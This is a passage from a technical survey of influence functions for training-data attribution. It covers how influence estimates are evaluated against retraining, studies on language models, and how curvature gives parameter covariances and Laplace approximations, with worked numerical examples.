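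Some methods are designed to measure a small change around the trained model. *Measuring Stochastic Data Complexity with Boltzmann Influence Functions* (2024) uses a proximal Bregman objective to define how the model responds to an additional example, so influence functions approximate that response directly.

Developers can also use the PBRF to test numerical methods, because they can compute it by ordinary optimisation and compare it with an influence estimate without the noise of retraining. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopts it as the target for large language models, where retraining for each example is infeasible. High scores in that setting identify passages to which the finished model is sensitive, but only retraining can show whether the model would have behaved differently without those passages.

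## How well influence estimates predict retraining and find relevant data

Researchers test influence scores either by retraining on altered data or by checking whether high-scoring examples are relevant to the query. A method can do well on one test and badly on another because the tests differ in how much data they remove and how much random variation they average out.

### Leave-one-out correlation

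The most direct test is to remove one training example, retrain, and record how the query's loss changes. Researchers repeat this for other examples and correlate the measured changes with the predicted ones, using Pearson correlation to compare the values or Spearman correlation to compare only the rankings.

In a large dataset, the random variation between training runs can be much bigger than the effect of one example. If the noise in a single retraining run is ten times the typical effect, even perfect predictions would have a correlation of only about 0.10 with the measured changes. Averaging 100 runs for each example would raise the correlation to 0.71.

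We can estimate the noise by running the whole retraining test twice with different random seeds. *A Versatile Influence Function for Data Attribution with Non-Decomposable Loss* (2024) treats the correlation between two such runs as an upper limit on how well influence estimates can correlate with retraining results. For a model of survival times on one medical dataset, the two runs correlated at 0.997, and the influence estimates matched the retraining results equally well. With noisier training, the true limit is higher than this check suggests, because both runs contain noise but perfect predictions would not. If two independent runs correlate at 0.5, perfect predictions would correlate with either one at about 0.71.

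### The linear datamodelling score

The LDS reduces the noise problem by removing many examples at once, often half of the training data. For each random subset, the summed influence scores of the examples left out predict how much the query's loss rises. The LDS is the Spearman correlation between these predictions and the retraining results.

If the effects of individual examples add up, the typical variation between random halves of N examples is √N/2 times the effect of one example, or 50 times for 10,000 examples. With the same training noise as before, perfect predictions would have a correlation of about 0.98 instead of 0.10. A method can therefore get a reasonable LDS even if its leave-one-out correlation is close to zero.

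However, the LDS is a weak test of the top of the ranking. Suppose ten of the 10,000 examples have five times the typical effect. A method that gave those ten a score of zero and every other example the correct score would still have a correlation of about 0.99, although it missed the examples a user would want to find. The LDS also doesn't measure whether the scale of the predictions is right, and it is lower for additive scores when similar examples can replace one another.

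### Removing or recognising the top-ranked examples

Another test removes the k highest-scoring examples, retrains, and compares the result with removing k random ones. Mlodozeniec and colleagues used this alongside the LDS for diffusion models. It tests the top of the ranking, which the LDS nearly ignores, but it measures only the group's total effect, which might come from a few of its members. If near-duplicates of the removed examples stay in the training set, the effect may be small even if the ranking is right. Random examples can also be too weak a comparison, since long sentences, for instance, may affect every query more than short ones do.

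Retrieval tests avoid retraining by using queries whose relevant training examples are already known. One measure is precision at 10, the share of the ten highest-scoring examples that are relevant. The result depends on a person's definition of relevance, which may not match what the model learned from. For example, a passage can state a fact without affecting the model's answer, and a model can learn a grammatical rule from sentences that never use the construction being tested.

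### Early evidence on depth and weight decay

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, ran leave-one-out tests on a range of networks, each time continuing training from the trained parameters. They began with Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers, where they could compute the exact Hessian. For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the Spearman correlation was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without. The correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.56 as the width increased from 8 to 50 units, and it also fell in deeper networks.

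The table shows their Spearman correlations for image classifiers. Each value uses the test image with the highest loss and its 40 most influential training images.

| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, no weight decay | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
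| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

With weight decay, the correlation fell as the networks got deeper. Weight decay raised the correlation for every MNIST network but lowered it for three of the five CIFAR-10 networks. Each correlation was computed from only 40 training images, which gives a standard error of up to about 0.16, so many of these differences could be due to chance. For the small network with weight decay, correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images, and they were much lower for training images with middling scores than for the most influential ones.

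On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, the correlations for two test images were below 0.15. Basu and colleagues doubted these measurements because training the original model for two more epochs, without removing any images, lowered the loss on one test image by 0.679. The leave-one-out runs also lasted two extra epochs, so random variation in this further training could easily hide the effect of removing one image.

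Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network and found no statistically significant effect of width or depth. They attribute the earlier result to a lack of repetition. But they retrained only the last layer and used only its gradients. With the other layers fixed, the loss is convex no matter how deep the network is, so their test could have missed a problem caused by depth. On larger image classifiers, they too found that the correlation dropped sharply as the number of parameters grew.

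Their criticisms of the test design are more convincing. They show two sets of results, each with a Spearman correlation of about 0.85. In one, the predictions match the measured changes apart from their scale, while in the other the two differ substantially. When they retrained a network on MNIST, the test loss also jumped sharply, which suggests that the network had left its original minimum and that the measured change was no longer the small local shift that the influence formula describes.

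### Predicting a distribution of trained models

In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues treat a trained model as one random draw from a distribution that depends on the dataset. The aim of attribution is then to predict how removing an example changes that distribution. On this view, leave-one-out retraining is a sound method with noisy results.

For example, suppose the query's loss has a standard deviation of 0.1 between runs, and removing an example raises the average loss by 0.01. To measure this shift with a standard error of 0.005, we would need 800 training runs with the example and 800 without it. A single pair of runs would give us almost no information about the shift, whether or not the influence score was correct.

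Training several models on the full dataset and applying the estimated parameter shift to each one predicts the new distribution of outputs without retraining. Comparing the outputs before and after the shift can reveal effects that an average misses. In a small regression example, removing one data point changed the average prediction the most, while removing another changed the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. On MNIST, influence functions identified images whose removal would reduce the variance of a network's output, and retraining confirmed the reduction.

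The ordinary LDS compares only average effects, so Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues propose versions that compare variances or whole distributions. Their experiments used small networks, and it is unclear how many models we would need to train for larger ones. The method also suits questions about a training procedure better than those about one released model, which may respond differently from the average.

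### Following the training run

Influence functions use only the final model. Unrolled differentiation instead tracks how a small change in an example's weight would have affected every training step. Let r be the derivative of the parameters with respect to ε, the amount by which we reduce the example's weight. For gradient descent on the full training set with learning rate η, each step updates r to

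(I − ηH)r + ηg,

where H and g are the Hessian and the example's gradient at that step.

If H and g stay constant, r approaches H⁻¹g, the ordinary influence formula. In the clinic model, we can keep them constant by starting both parameters at their trained values. After 100 steps with η = 0.5, r has reached its final value for the large clinic's parameter, but only 63% of its final value for the small clinic's. Unrolling therefore accounts for training that stops before the flatter directions converge.

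*Distributional Training Data Attribution* proves that this convergence also happens with random batches and a non-convex loss. The proof requires a suitably shrinking learning rate and convergence to a local minimum, and it leaves out any movement along completely flat directions. In a regression on concrete strength, the correlation between unrolled and ordinary influence estimates reached about 0.9 late in training.

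TracIn also uses gradients from several points in training, but it simply adds up their dot products with the query's gradient. Schioppa and colleagues point out that this ignores the order of the steps, although each step changes the effect of the earlier ones. Along a direction with curvature 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, every later step multiplies an effect by 0.9, so 0.5% of it remains after 50 steps, but TracIn still counts it in full.

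Calculating influence forwards through training requires a separate calculation for each training example or group, while working backwards from a query's gradient scores all training examples at once but must be repeated for each query. MAGIC works backwards. It was much more accurate than EK-FAC in the GPT-2 tests by Quirke and colleagues, which shows how much accuracy we can lose by using only the final model. SOURCE, which Bae, Lin and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs less computation because it divides training into a few stages and treats the curvature as constant within each. Sindlinger and colleagues still left both methods out of their language-model tests because neither scales well to many queries.

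Methods that follow the training run can still give inaccurate scores. Deng and colleagues point out that existing ones assume plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), while most modern models are trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam. AdamW keeps running averages of the gradient and its square, so a change at one step also affects later steps through these averages. Their version tracks both the averages and the parameters, and its computation likewise grows in proportion to the number of training steps.

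They tested how well each method predicts the effect of leaving an example out of a single training step while repeating the rest of the run exactly. The table shows Spearman correlations at the highest and lowest learning rates they report.

| Model and data | Learning rate | Assuming SGD | Tracking AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
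| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, WikiText | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, WikiText | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters, Alpaca | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters, Alpaca | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Most of the remaining error comes from treating the effect on the parameters as linear. This error grows with the learning rate and the number of steps left in the run. This agrees with Schioppa and colleagues' upper bound on how far two training runs diverge, which grows exponentially with the sum of the learning rates. Methods that follow training are therefore most reliable for short fine-tuning runs with low learning rates. They also need records of the training run, which people who download a finished model rarely have.

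### Influence scores in large language models

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to compute influence scores for language models with up to 52 billion parameters. They inspected the top-ranked passages rather than retraining the models. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, the scores mostly reflected surface features of the text, although the matches became more abstract in larger models.

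Two later studies, both cited by Sindlinger and colleagues, checked whether influential passages contained the facts that a model had recalled. Chang and colleagues found that TrackStar was worse at finding such passages than BM25, a keyword search that gives more weight to rare words. Ruis and colleagues (2025) studied models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and found supporting documents among the 500 most influential for only 30–55% of facts. Neither result shows whether the models had learned the facts from the passages that the scores missed.

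### A controlled test with grammar and facts

In November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues published an experiment designed to fill this gap:

1. Choose a property, such as a grammatical construction, and find the training sentences that contain it.
2. Train one model on the whole corpus and another without those sentences.
3. Keep the test items that the full model gets right and the filtered model gets wrong.
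4. For each item, score the training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on an incorrect version, such as "The boy hurt herself" instead of "The boy hurt himself".
5. Count how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences contain the property.

The subtraction in step 4 cancels the influence of features that the two versions share. The models used the GPT-2 architecture, had 125 or 356 million parameters, and were trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. To save computation, the researchers scored a sample of 5 million sentences, plus the removed sentences for each fact.

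Filtering usually had a large effect on grammatical accuracy. With 5.6 billion tokens, accuracy on reflexives such as "himself" fell from 75.0% to 49.9%, which is no better than guessing. For "there is" sentences with quantifiers, accuracy fell only from 98.1% to 91.3%, perhaps because the filter missed some examples or the construction is easy to learn.

The table shows precision at 10 for the largest grammar model with three treatments of curvature.

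| Construction | Test items | No curvature | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives | 354 | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |
| Negative polarity items ("anymore") | 33 | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| "There is" with quantifiers | 69 | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| Questions with "which" or "who" | 191 | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |

K-FAC was best for all four constructions, but BM25 reached 100% on reflexives, probably because the subtraction left little more than a search for the word "himself". BM25 matched K-FAC on questions and did worse on the other two constructions. Many influential sentences that lacked the exact construction were still related to it. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn to use "himself" after "the boy".

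The percentages also depend on how we decide that a model has learned an item. Sindlinger and colleagues compared the total probabilities of the correct and incorrect sentences. When they adjusted for sentence length instead, K-FAC's precision rose to 46.2% for reflexives and fell to 27.5% for negative polarity items, of which only eight remained. The three methods ranked the same either way. All the models used a single random seed, so we can't tell how much precision varies between training runs.

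In ordinary use, we may not have an incorrect version to subtract. Ranking by the correct sentence alone gave similar results for "there is" sentences, questions and facts, but the subtraction was essential for reflexives and negative polarity items.

### Why facts were harder

For facts such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, Sindlinger and colleagues removed sentences that mentioned both names, as well as sentences that mentioned only one, unless that name was very common. They considered only facts whose two names appeared together at least ten times in the corpus.

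| Training corpus | Facts considered | Accuracy before filtering | Accuracy after filtering | Facts used as queries | Best precision at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Corpus, 5.6 billion tokens | 601 | 18.8% | 15.1% | 52 | 35% |
| Wikipedia, 4.8 billion tokens | 3,221 | 20.5% | 17.3% | 261 | 26% |

TrackStar was the most precise method here, with K-FAC close behind. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two names, while 19% mentioned both. Fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", were also common and overlapped with these groups. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to their scaling of every gradient to length 1, which gives more weight to a single name in a very short sentence.

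The low precision may partly reflect real influence from sentences with only one of the names. Accuracy barely fell in the filtered model, which lacked the relevant sentences, so the models must often have relied on other clues, such as how common an answer is. Sentences with one name could supply such clues. BM25 did worse than the influence methods in the main comparison, but the subtraction put it at a disadvantage because the two versions differed only in the name of the answer. It did substantially better when it searched with the correct sentence alone.

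### Retraining without influential sentences

Sindlinger and colleagues did not retrain without the top-ranked sentences, so they could not check whether the seemingly irrelevant ones mattered. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this by retraining for 15 grammatical phenomena, using language models with 67 million parameters trained on about 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. Dai, Zhou and colleagues scored every sentence with EK-FAC and set aside those that directly contained the phenomenon. They then removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the corpus, and trained a new model from scratch.

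This lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency, for every phenomenon and all five starting models. The extra loss was between 3.2 and 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. It was also larger than the loss from removing 60,000 sentences chosen by BM25. Removing the sentences for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, but on the others by only 0.3.

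Direct examples made up 34.1% of the 60,000 most influential sentences for one phenomenon and less than 19% for each of the other 14. A retrieval test would have counted the rest as mistakes, although removing them clearly changed what the models learned. Low precision in such a test is therefore weak evidence against influence scores. For the five phenomena with enough direct examples, removing 60,000 random direct examples did less damage than removing the influential indirect ones. This doesn't mean that indirect sentences affect learning more on average, because only the indirect ones were chosen for their high scores.

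The experiment favours influence scores in some respects. The new models had the same initial weights and data order as the originals, which reduces noise. The largest losses were generally on phenomena that the original models had not learned well. Removing such a large group of examples also can't show whether the ranking within the group is accurate.

### Changing the query, and rewriting the examples

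A query's loss depends on everything in its text, so the most influential examples may relate to its topic or style instead of the behaviour we want to explain. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) found that scores based on the loss pick out examples linked to generic concepts in the query, while scores based on a measure of the target concept find examples of that concept more directly. Replacing the loss with such a measure changes only the query's gradient, so it works with any curvature approximation. Dai and colleagues similarly measured influence on the model's preference for a grammatical sentence over an ungrammatical one.

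Influence scores have been less successful at predicting the effects of changing fine-tuning data. Luo and colleagues studied whether models decline to answer questions that have no reliable answer. For each of four open models, they ranked the fine-tuning examples by their influence on this behaviour and selected the top and bottom 2.5%. They then either deleted the selected examples or doubled their weight, and retrained from the same base model with the data in the same order. The effects were weak and inconsistent, and sometimes the opposite of what the scores predicted. Other weights did not produce a consistent pattern either.

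Dai and colleagues removed a similar share of their data and found clear effects, but their models learned grammar from scratch, whereas those of Luo and colleagues had already learned a great deal in pretraining, perhaps including when to decline. Luo and colleagues also computed influence on the probability of particular refusals, but measured how often the models declined to answer new questions. An example can affect the probability of a particular refusal without noticeably changing how often the models decline new questions.

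Luo and colleagues had much more success when they kept the selected prompts but rewrote the responses. The models declined more often when the new responses were refusals and less often when they were direct answers. Both effects were larger than when they rewrote randomly chosen examples, so influence scores can help a developer decide which examples to edit. But rewriting a response changes the example's gradient, so the results don't show that the original examples had the effects the scores predicted.

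## Parameter covariance from curvature and gradient statistics

An influence score estimates how far the parameters shift when one example is removed from the training set. The same gradients and curvature can also be used to estimate a covariance matrix, which describes how much the parameters could vary overall. Its diagonal holds the variance of each parameter, and its other entries measure how pairs of parameters vary together. Researchers estimate this matrix with F⁻¹/N, H⁻¹/N or the sandwich covariance H⁻¹EH⁻¹/N. The three agree when the model describes the label noise correctly and there is enough data, but can otherwise differ greatly.

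### A Bayesian and a frequentist reading of each formula

In Bayesian statistics, the parameter covariance describes the posterior, the distribution of parameter settings that remain plausible given the data. In frequentist statistics, it describes how the trained parameters would change if they were trained on different data. *General Uncertainty Estimation with Delta Variances* (Schmitt, Shawe-Taylor and van Hasselt, 2025) gives both interpretations for each formula.

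| Covariance | Bayesian reading | Frequentist reading |
|---|---|---|
| F⁻¹/N | Posterior of a correct model with a lot of data | How unusual the query's gradient is among the training gradients |
| H⁻¹/N | Laplace approximation to the posterior | How far an added example with a wrong label would move the prediction |
| H⁻¹EH⁻¹/N | Posterior of an incorrect model with a lot of data | How much the prediction varies when we leave out or resample examples |

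The Bayesian interpretation of F⁻¹/N comes from the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, which states that the posterior approaches a Gaussian with this covariance as the data grow, whatever the prior. The theorem assumes there is a single best parameter setting that training locates more and more precisely, which is typically not true of neural networks. The frequentist interpretation requires only differentiable outputs and training that has converged to a local minimum. It compares the query's gradient with the spread of the training gradients in each direction, so the matrix used in practice is E.

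The Bayesian interpretation of H⁻¹/N requires a correct model and a posterior with a single, nearly quadratic peak, while the frequentist interpretation requires an invertible Hessian and bounded second derivatives. In the clinic model, adding a patient with a small weight w and a response 1 above the prediction raises the prediction by about w/98 at the large clinic and w/2 at the small one. The coefficients 1/98 and 1/2 are also the variances of the two predictions.

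Leaving out examples, the first frequentist reading of the sandwich, has the same mild requirements. Resampling the whole dataset has stricter ones.

Schmitt and colleagues suggest that users can fall back on the frequentist interpretation if their network violates the Bayesian assumptions. This is reasonable, but it can change what the number means. For example, a distance between gradients is not a variance, so we can't use it as an error bar without rescaling it.

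The Bayesian interpretation of the sandwich appears to be a mistake. Schmitt and colleagues base it on a 2012 theorem by Kleijn and van der Vaart about incorrect models, but the posterior covariance in that theorem is H⁻¹/N. The sandwich is the covariance of the trained parameters over repeated datasets. In the three-point regression, with a flat prior and an assumed noise variance of 1, the posterior variance of θ is exactly 1/14 whatever the labels are, whereas the sandwich depends on the labels. *Ribbon* (2026) draws the same distinction and gives a different Bayesian derivation of the sandwich, which assigns random weights to the training examples instead of relying on the model's noise assumption.

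### When the formulas agree and when they separate

If the model is correct, E, F and H converge to the same matrix as the amount of data grows, so the sandwich becomes H⁻¹HH⁻¹/N = H⁻¹/N. *Robust Standard Errors for Bayesian Posterior Functionals via the Infinitesimal Jackknife* (2026) credits the general result for incorrect models to Huber (1967) and White (1982).

The formulas give different variances when the noise differs from what the model assumes. Suppose the small clinic's two patients have responses of ±3, so the noise variance is about 9 instead of 1. The total curvature for b is 2 and the total of E is 18. The inverse Hessian gives a variance of 1/2. The sandwich gives 18/2² = 4.5, which is the correct variance for the mean of two measurements with a noise variance of 9. Inverting E gives 1/18, an estimate that shrinks as the noise grows when it should increase.

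More data doesn't remove the difference if the model has the wrong form. For the straight line fitted to y = x + x²/2 plus unit noise, the average Hessian is 1 for both parameters, and E is 1.5 for the intercept and 3.5 for the slope. The inverse Hessian therefore gives a variance of 1/N for the slope, while the sandwich gives 3.5/N. Estimating the noise variance from the residuals gives 1.5/N for both parameters, which is right for the intercept but less than half the correct value for the slope.

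Some models use a loss that is not meant to describe the noise. One example is quantile regression, which predicts a chosen percentile instead of the mean. *Laplace Approximations for Mixed-Effects and Gaussian Process Quantile Regression* (2026) reports that a sandwich correction gave intervals with the correct coverage for models with one level of grouping. An alternative is to multiply the whole covariance by a constant, but the paper reports that the constant was difficult to choose reliably from the data.

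The sandwich corrects the variance but not the prediction. At x = 3, the fitted line predicts 3.5, while the true average is 7.5. With 10,000 examples, the sandwich gives this prediction a standard deviation of about 0.06. The statistician David Freedman objected in 2006 that an accurate standard error for a model's parameters is of little use if the model is badly wrong.

### The Laplace approximation with a prior

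The Laplace approximation usually includes a prior, which describes the parameters that are plausible before seeing the data. The derivation has four steps:

1. Give each parameter a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance 1/α. The constant α is the prior precision.
2. Apply Bayes' rule. The negative log-posterior is NL(θ) + (α/2)‖θ‖² plus a constant, where L is the average training loss. This is the objective for training with weight decay, so the trained parameters θ* are the most probable ones.
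3. Expand this expression to second order around θ*. Its slope there is zero, and its second derivative is NH + αI.
4. Change the sign and exponentiate. The result is a Gaussian with mean θ* and covariance (NH + αI)⁻¹.

Faller and Martin (2026), in *Low Rank Based Subspace Inference for the Laplace Approximation*, follow this derivation and then replace H with G to avoid negative eigenvalues. The result is Gaussian only because the expansion stops at second order. *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (2026) therefore treats it as a pragmatic local estimate around one trained solution, since the full posterior may have many peaks. The prior should match the weight decay used in training, because otherwise θ* isn't the peak of the posterior and the slope in step 3 isn't zero.

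Taking out a factor of N shows that the prior acts as damping:

(NH + αI)⁻¹ = (1/N)(H + (α/N)I)⁻¹, so λ = α/N.

In the clinic model with α = 1, the variance falls from 1/98 to 1/99 for the large clinic and from 1/2 to 1/3 for the small one. A direction with no curvature keeps its prior variance of 1/α, so its variance depends only on our choice of prior.

Damping that suits an influence calculation may imply a poor prior. Klochkov and Liu used λ = 5 for language models. With a million training examples, that corresponds to a prior precision of 5 million, or a prior standard deviation of 0.00045 for each parameter. A Laplace approximation with this prior would assign almost no uncertainty to almost every parameter.

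### Choosing the prior precision by marginal likelihood

The marginal likelihood is the probability that the model gives to the training labels when we average over all parameter settings, weighted by the prior. The Laplace approximation turns this average into a formula. If kⱼ are the eigenvalues of the total curvature, then

log Pr(data | α) ≈ −NL(θ*) − (α/2)‖θ*‖² − ½ Σⱼ log(1 + kⱼ/α).

The first term rewards a good fit. The second penalises parameters that are large compared with the prior's width. The third penalises each direction according to how much the data narrowed it, so a very wide prior is penalised for allowing many settings that the data rule out. Maximising over α while treating the curvature as fixed gives

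α = γ/‖θ*‖², where γ = Σⱼ kⱼ/(kⱼ + α).

Here γ is MacKay's count of the parameters that the data determine. In the three-point regression with unit noise, this gives α = 0.71. The variance of θ falls only from 0.071 to 0.068 because the data determine θ well.

We could instead choose α by how well the resulting predictions fit some data. Weber, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025) say in *laplax Laplace Approximations with JAX* that this often gives better predictions, but that using the marginal likelihood takes less computation because it doesn't require inverting the matrix or making predictions. They illustrated both methods with a small network fitted to noisy samples of a sine wave. The table shows the negative log-likelihood of the linearised network's predictions (lower is better).

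| Curvature | Marginal likelihood, prior only | Predictive loss, prior only | Marginal likelihood, prior and noise | Predictive loss, prior and noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full matrix | 0.85 | 1.44 | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| Low-rank | 0.94 | 1.38 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Diagonal | 0.77 | 2.12 | 2.24 | 2.58 |
| Last layer only | 1.53 | 1.28 | 0.48 | 0.45 |

Neither method was consistently better. Tuning the noise variance as well as the prior gave the lowest loss for every version except the diagonal one, although part of the improvement may come from switching from grid search to gradient descent. The results suggest that a good prior doesn't make up for a wrong noise variance, but one small regression isn't enough to decide which method to use.

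### Diagonal, Kronecker, low-rank and last-layer versions

Large networks need a compressed version of the covariance. The diagonal version keeps only the diagonal of the total curvature and adds α to each entry. Suppose a model predicts θ₁ + θ₂ for every input and has 100 training examples, unit noise and α = 1. The full covariance gives the sum a variance of 0.010 and each parameter a variance of 0.50, because the data determine only the sum. The diagonal version gives the sum a variance of 0.020, which is twice as large, and each parameter a variance of 0.0099, which is about 50 times too small.

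The Kronecker version takes the K-FAC approximation, multiplies each of its eigenvalues by N, adds α, and inverts the result. According to Faller and Martin, it outperforms the diagonal version and scales to large networks.

Low-rank versions keep only the m steepest directions, usually found with the Lanczos algorithm, which builds approximate eigenvectors from matrix-vector products. How they treat the other directions matters a great deal, because flat directions have the largest variances. *Stochastic Lanczos Quadrature for Computational Uncertainty in Linear Algebra* (2026) points out that a plain rank-m inverse gives these directions zero variance. If we keep only the steepest direction in the clinic model with α = 1, the small clinic's parameter gets a variance of 0 from the plain inverse, or 1 if we add the prior to the low-rank curvature before inverting. The correct value is 1/3.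 The paper's method estimates the total missing variance and spreads most of it evenly over the remaining directions, which preserves the total but not the differences between directions.

Faller and Martin choose directions by their effect on predictions instead of their curvature. They derive the subspace that best reproduces the full Laplace approximation's prediction covariance for a given set of inputs. On problems small enough to check, a subspace whose dimension was less than 1% of the number of network parameters came close to the full result. Finding this subspace requires the full covariance, so it serves as a benchmark. Their practical version uses K-FAC or a diagonal matrix to choose the directions, then computes the curvature of G within them. This version was generally closer to the full result than methods that select individual parameters.

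The last-layer Laplace approximation treats the earlier layers as known. The outputs are linear in the last layer's weights, so the network needs no linearisation, as *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig, 2025) notes. A last layer with 1,000 inputs and 10 outputs has 10,000 weights, so its full covariance takes only 400 MB at four bytes per entry. But fixing parameters can only remove variance, so with the same prior and curvature, last-layer uncertainty can't exceed that of the full Laplace approximation.

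### The bias from mini-batches

Curvature is expensive to compute on the whole training set, but it can be estimated from one random batch. The largest eigenvalues of the batch's curvature matrix tend to be too large, even though each entry of the matrix is correct on average. In *Debiasing Mini-Batch Quadratics for Applications in Deep Learning*, Tatzel, Mucsányi and colleagues (2024) trained an image classifier on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and found the 100 directions of highest curvature of G for a batch of 512 images. Along these directions, the batch's curvature was roughly ten times that of the full dataset. Where the prior is negligible, using the batch's curvature makes the variance along these directions about ten times too small and the standard deviation about three times too small.

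Tatzel and colleagues explain this as regression to the mean. The eigenvectors are the directions where the curvature happens to be highest for that batch, and other batches have lower curvature along them. The bias was smaller with 2,048 images but did not disappear. The trace of the matrix is correct on average, so a batch that overestimates the curvature in some directions must tend to underestimate it in others, and the variance in those directions will be too large.

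One possible remedy, based on this explanation, is to find the directions with one batch and measure the curvature along them with another. Tatzel and colleagues report that a mini-batch Laplace approximation can be a good substitute for the full-batch one once the bias is corrected.

### The sandwich as a sum of squared influences

The sandwich covariance follows directly from the influence formula. Removing example i shifts the parameters by about H⁻¹gᵢ/N. If we take the outer product of each shift with itself and add them up, we get

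Σᵢ (H⁻¹gᵢ/N)(H⁻¹gᵢ/N)ᵀ = H⁻¹(Σᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ)H⁻¹/N² = H⁻¹EH⁻¹/N,

because Σᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ = NE. Each diagonal entry is the sum of the squared influences on one parameter. There is no mean to subtract, because the gradients average to zero at a minimum. This is Jaeckel's infinitesimal jackknife. It also works for predictions: if u is the gradient of a prediction, its variance is Σᵢ (uᵀH⁻¹gᵢ/N)². Anyone who has computed every training example's influence on a prediction can therefore get its variance by squaring and adding the results.

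Resampling the data shows why this sum is a variance. Each example gets a random weight of 1 + ε or 1 − ε, with equal probability. Setting ε = 1 drops a random half of the examples and doubles the weight of the rest. To first order in ε, example i shifts the parameters by ±εH⁻¹gᵢ/N. The signs are independent, so the variances add, and dividing their sum by ε² gives the sandwich. Schmitt and colleagues prove both results for small ε. The proofs require only a local minimum, so they describe how the parameters would move around the trained solution and leave out the variation from retraining with new random weights.

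### Four variances for one slope

The regression y = θx, fitted to the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 4), shows how far the formulas can disagree. The total curvature is 14, while the total of E, the sum of the squared gradients, is 1.93.

| Method | Calculation | Variance of θ |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse G, unit noise | 1/14 | 0.071 |
| Inverse E | 1/1.93 | 0.519 |
| Sandwich | 1.93/14² | 0.0098 |
| Textbook formula, estimated noise | 0.179/14 | 0.0128 |

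The sandwich is indeed the sum of the squared influences: 0.0153² + 0.0612² + 0.0765² = 0.0098.

Most of the spread among the estimates comes from the noise variance. Inverse G assumes that it is 1. The textbook formula estimates it as 0.179, the sum of the squared residuals (0.357) divided by the number of points minus the number of parameters (2), so its parameter variance is 0.179 times that of inverse G. The sandwich estimate is slightly lower because it doesn't correct for the fitted parameter. It also gives more weight to residuals at large x, which raises the estimate here and partly offsets the missing correction.

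Inverse E adjusts for the noise in the wrong direction, as it did at the small clinic. The total of E is 0.138 times the total curvature. The sandwich multiplies the variance from inverse G by this factor, while inverse E divides by it, so the variance from inverse E is 53 times that from the sandwich.

The choice between inverse G and the textbook formula depends on whether we know the noise level in advance. We can't decide from the data alone, because residuals this small would occur by chance about 16% of the time if the noise variance were 1. The sandwich is also likely to be too low with only three points, because its influence estimates ignore leverage. Replacing them with the true leave-one-out changes gives a sum of squares of 0.054, more than five times as large.

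For this regression, inverse E is a reasonable choice only if the noise variance is close to 1 and there are enough data for E to approach G. Schmitt and colleagues nevertheless use it as their standard choice, often taking its diagonal from Adam's running averages. Before evaluating the likelihood of their predictions, they fitted a scaling factor for the variances on validation data. This can correct an error that is the same for every prediction, but not one that varies between directions.

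### Why the three covariances agreed in two networks

Nilsen, Munthe-Kaas and colleagues (2019), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Learning Classification by the Delta Method*, compared the inverse Hessian, inverse E and the sandwich in two convolutional classifiers with about 93,000 and 123,000 parameters. They computed the standard deviation of every class probability with each covariance, then fitted straight lines relating the results. The squared correlations were all at least 0.990. The slopes for the test images, shown below, are the ratios between the standard deviations.

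| Dataset | Inverse E ÷ inverse Hessian | Sandwich ÷ inverse Hessian | Sandwich ÷ inverse E |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.22 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.07 | 1.01 | 0.95 |

Correlation ignores scale, so the high correlations are consistent with the scale errors in the regression. In the regression, the variance of the prediction at x is x² times the variance of θ. The prediction variances from the four methods are therefore perfectly correlated across inputs, even though they differ by up to a factor of 53. In the two classifiers, the gradient of a class probability π contains the factor π(1 − π), which is the same for all three covariances. An image that the network classifies with a probability near 0.5 therefore tends to get a high uncertainty from each of the three.

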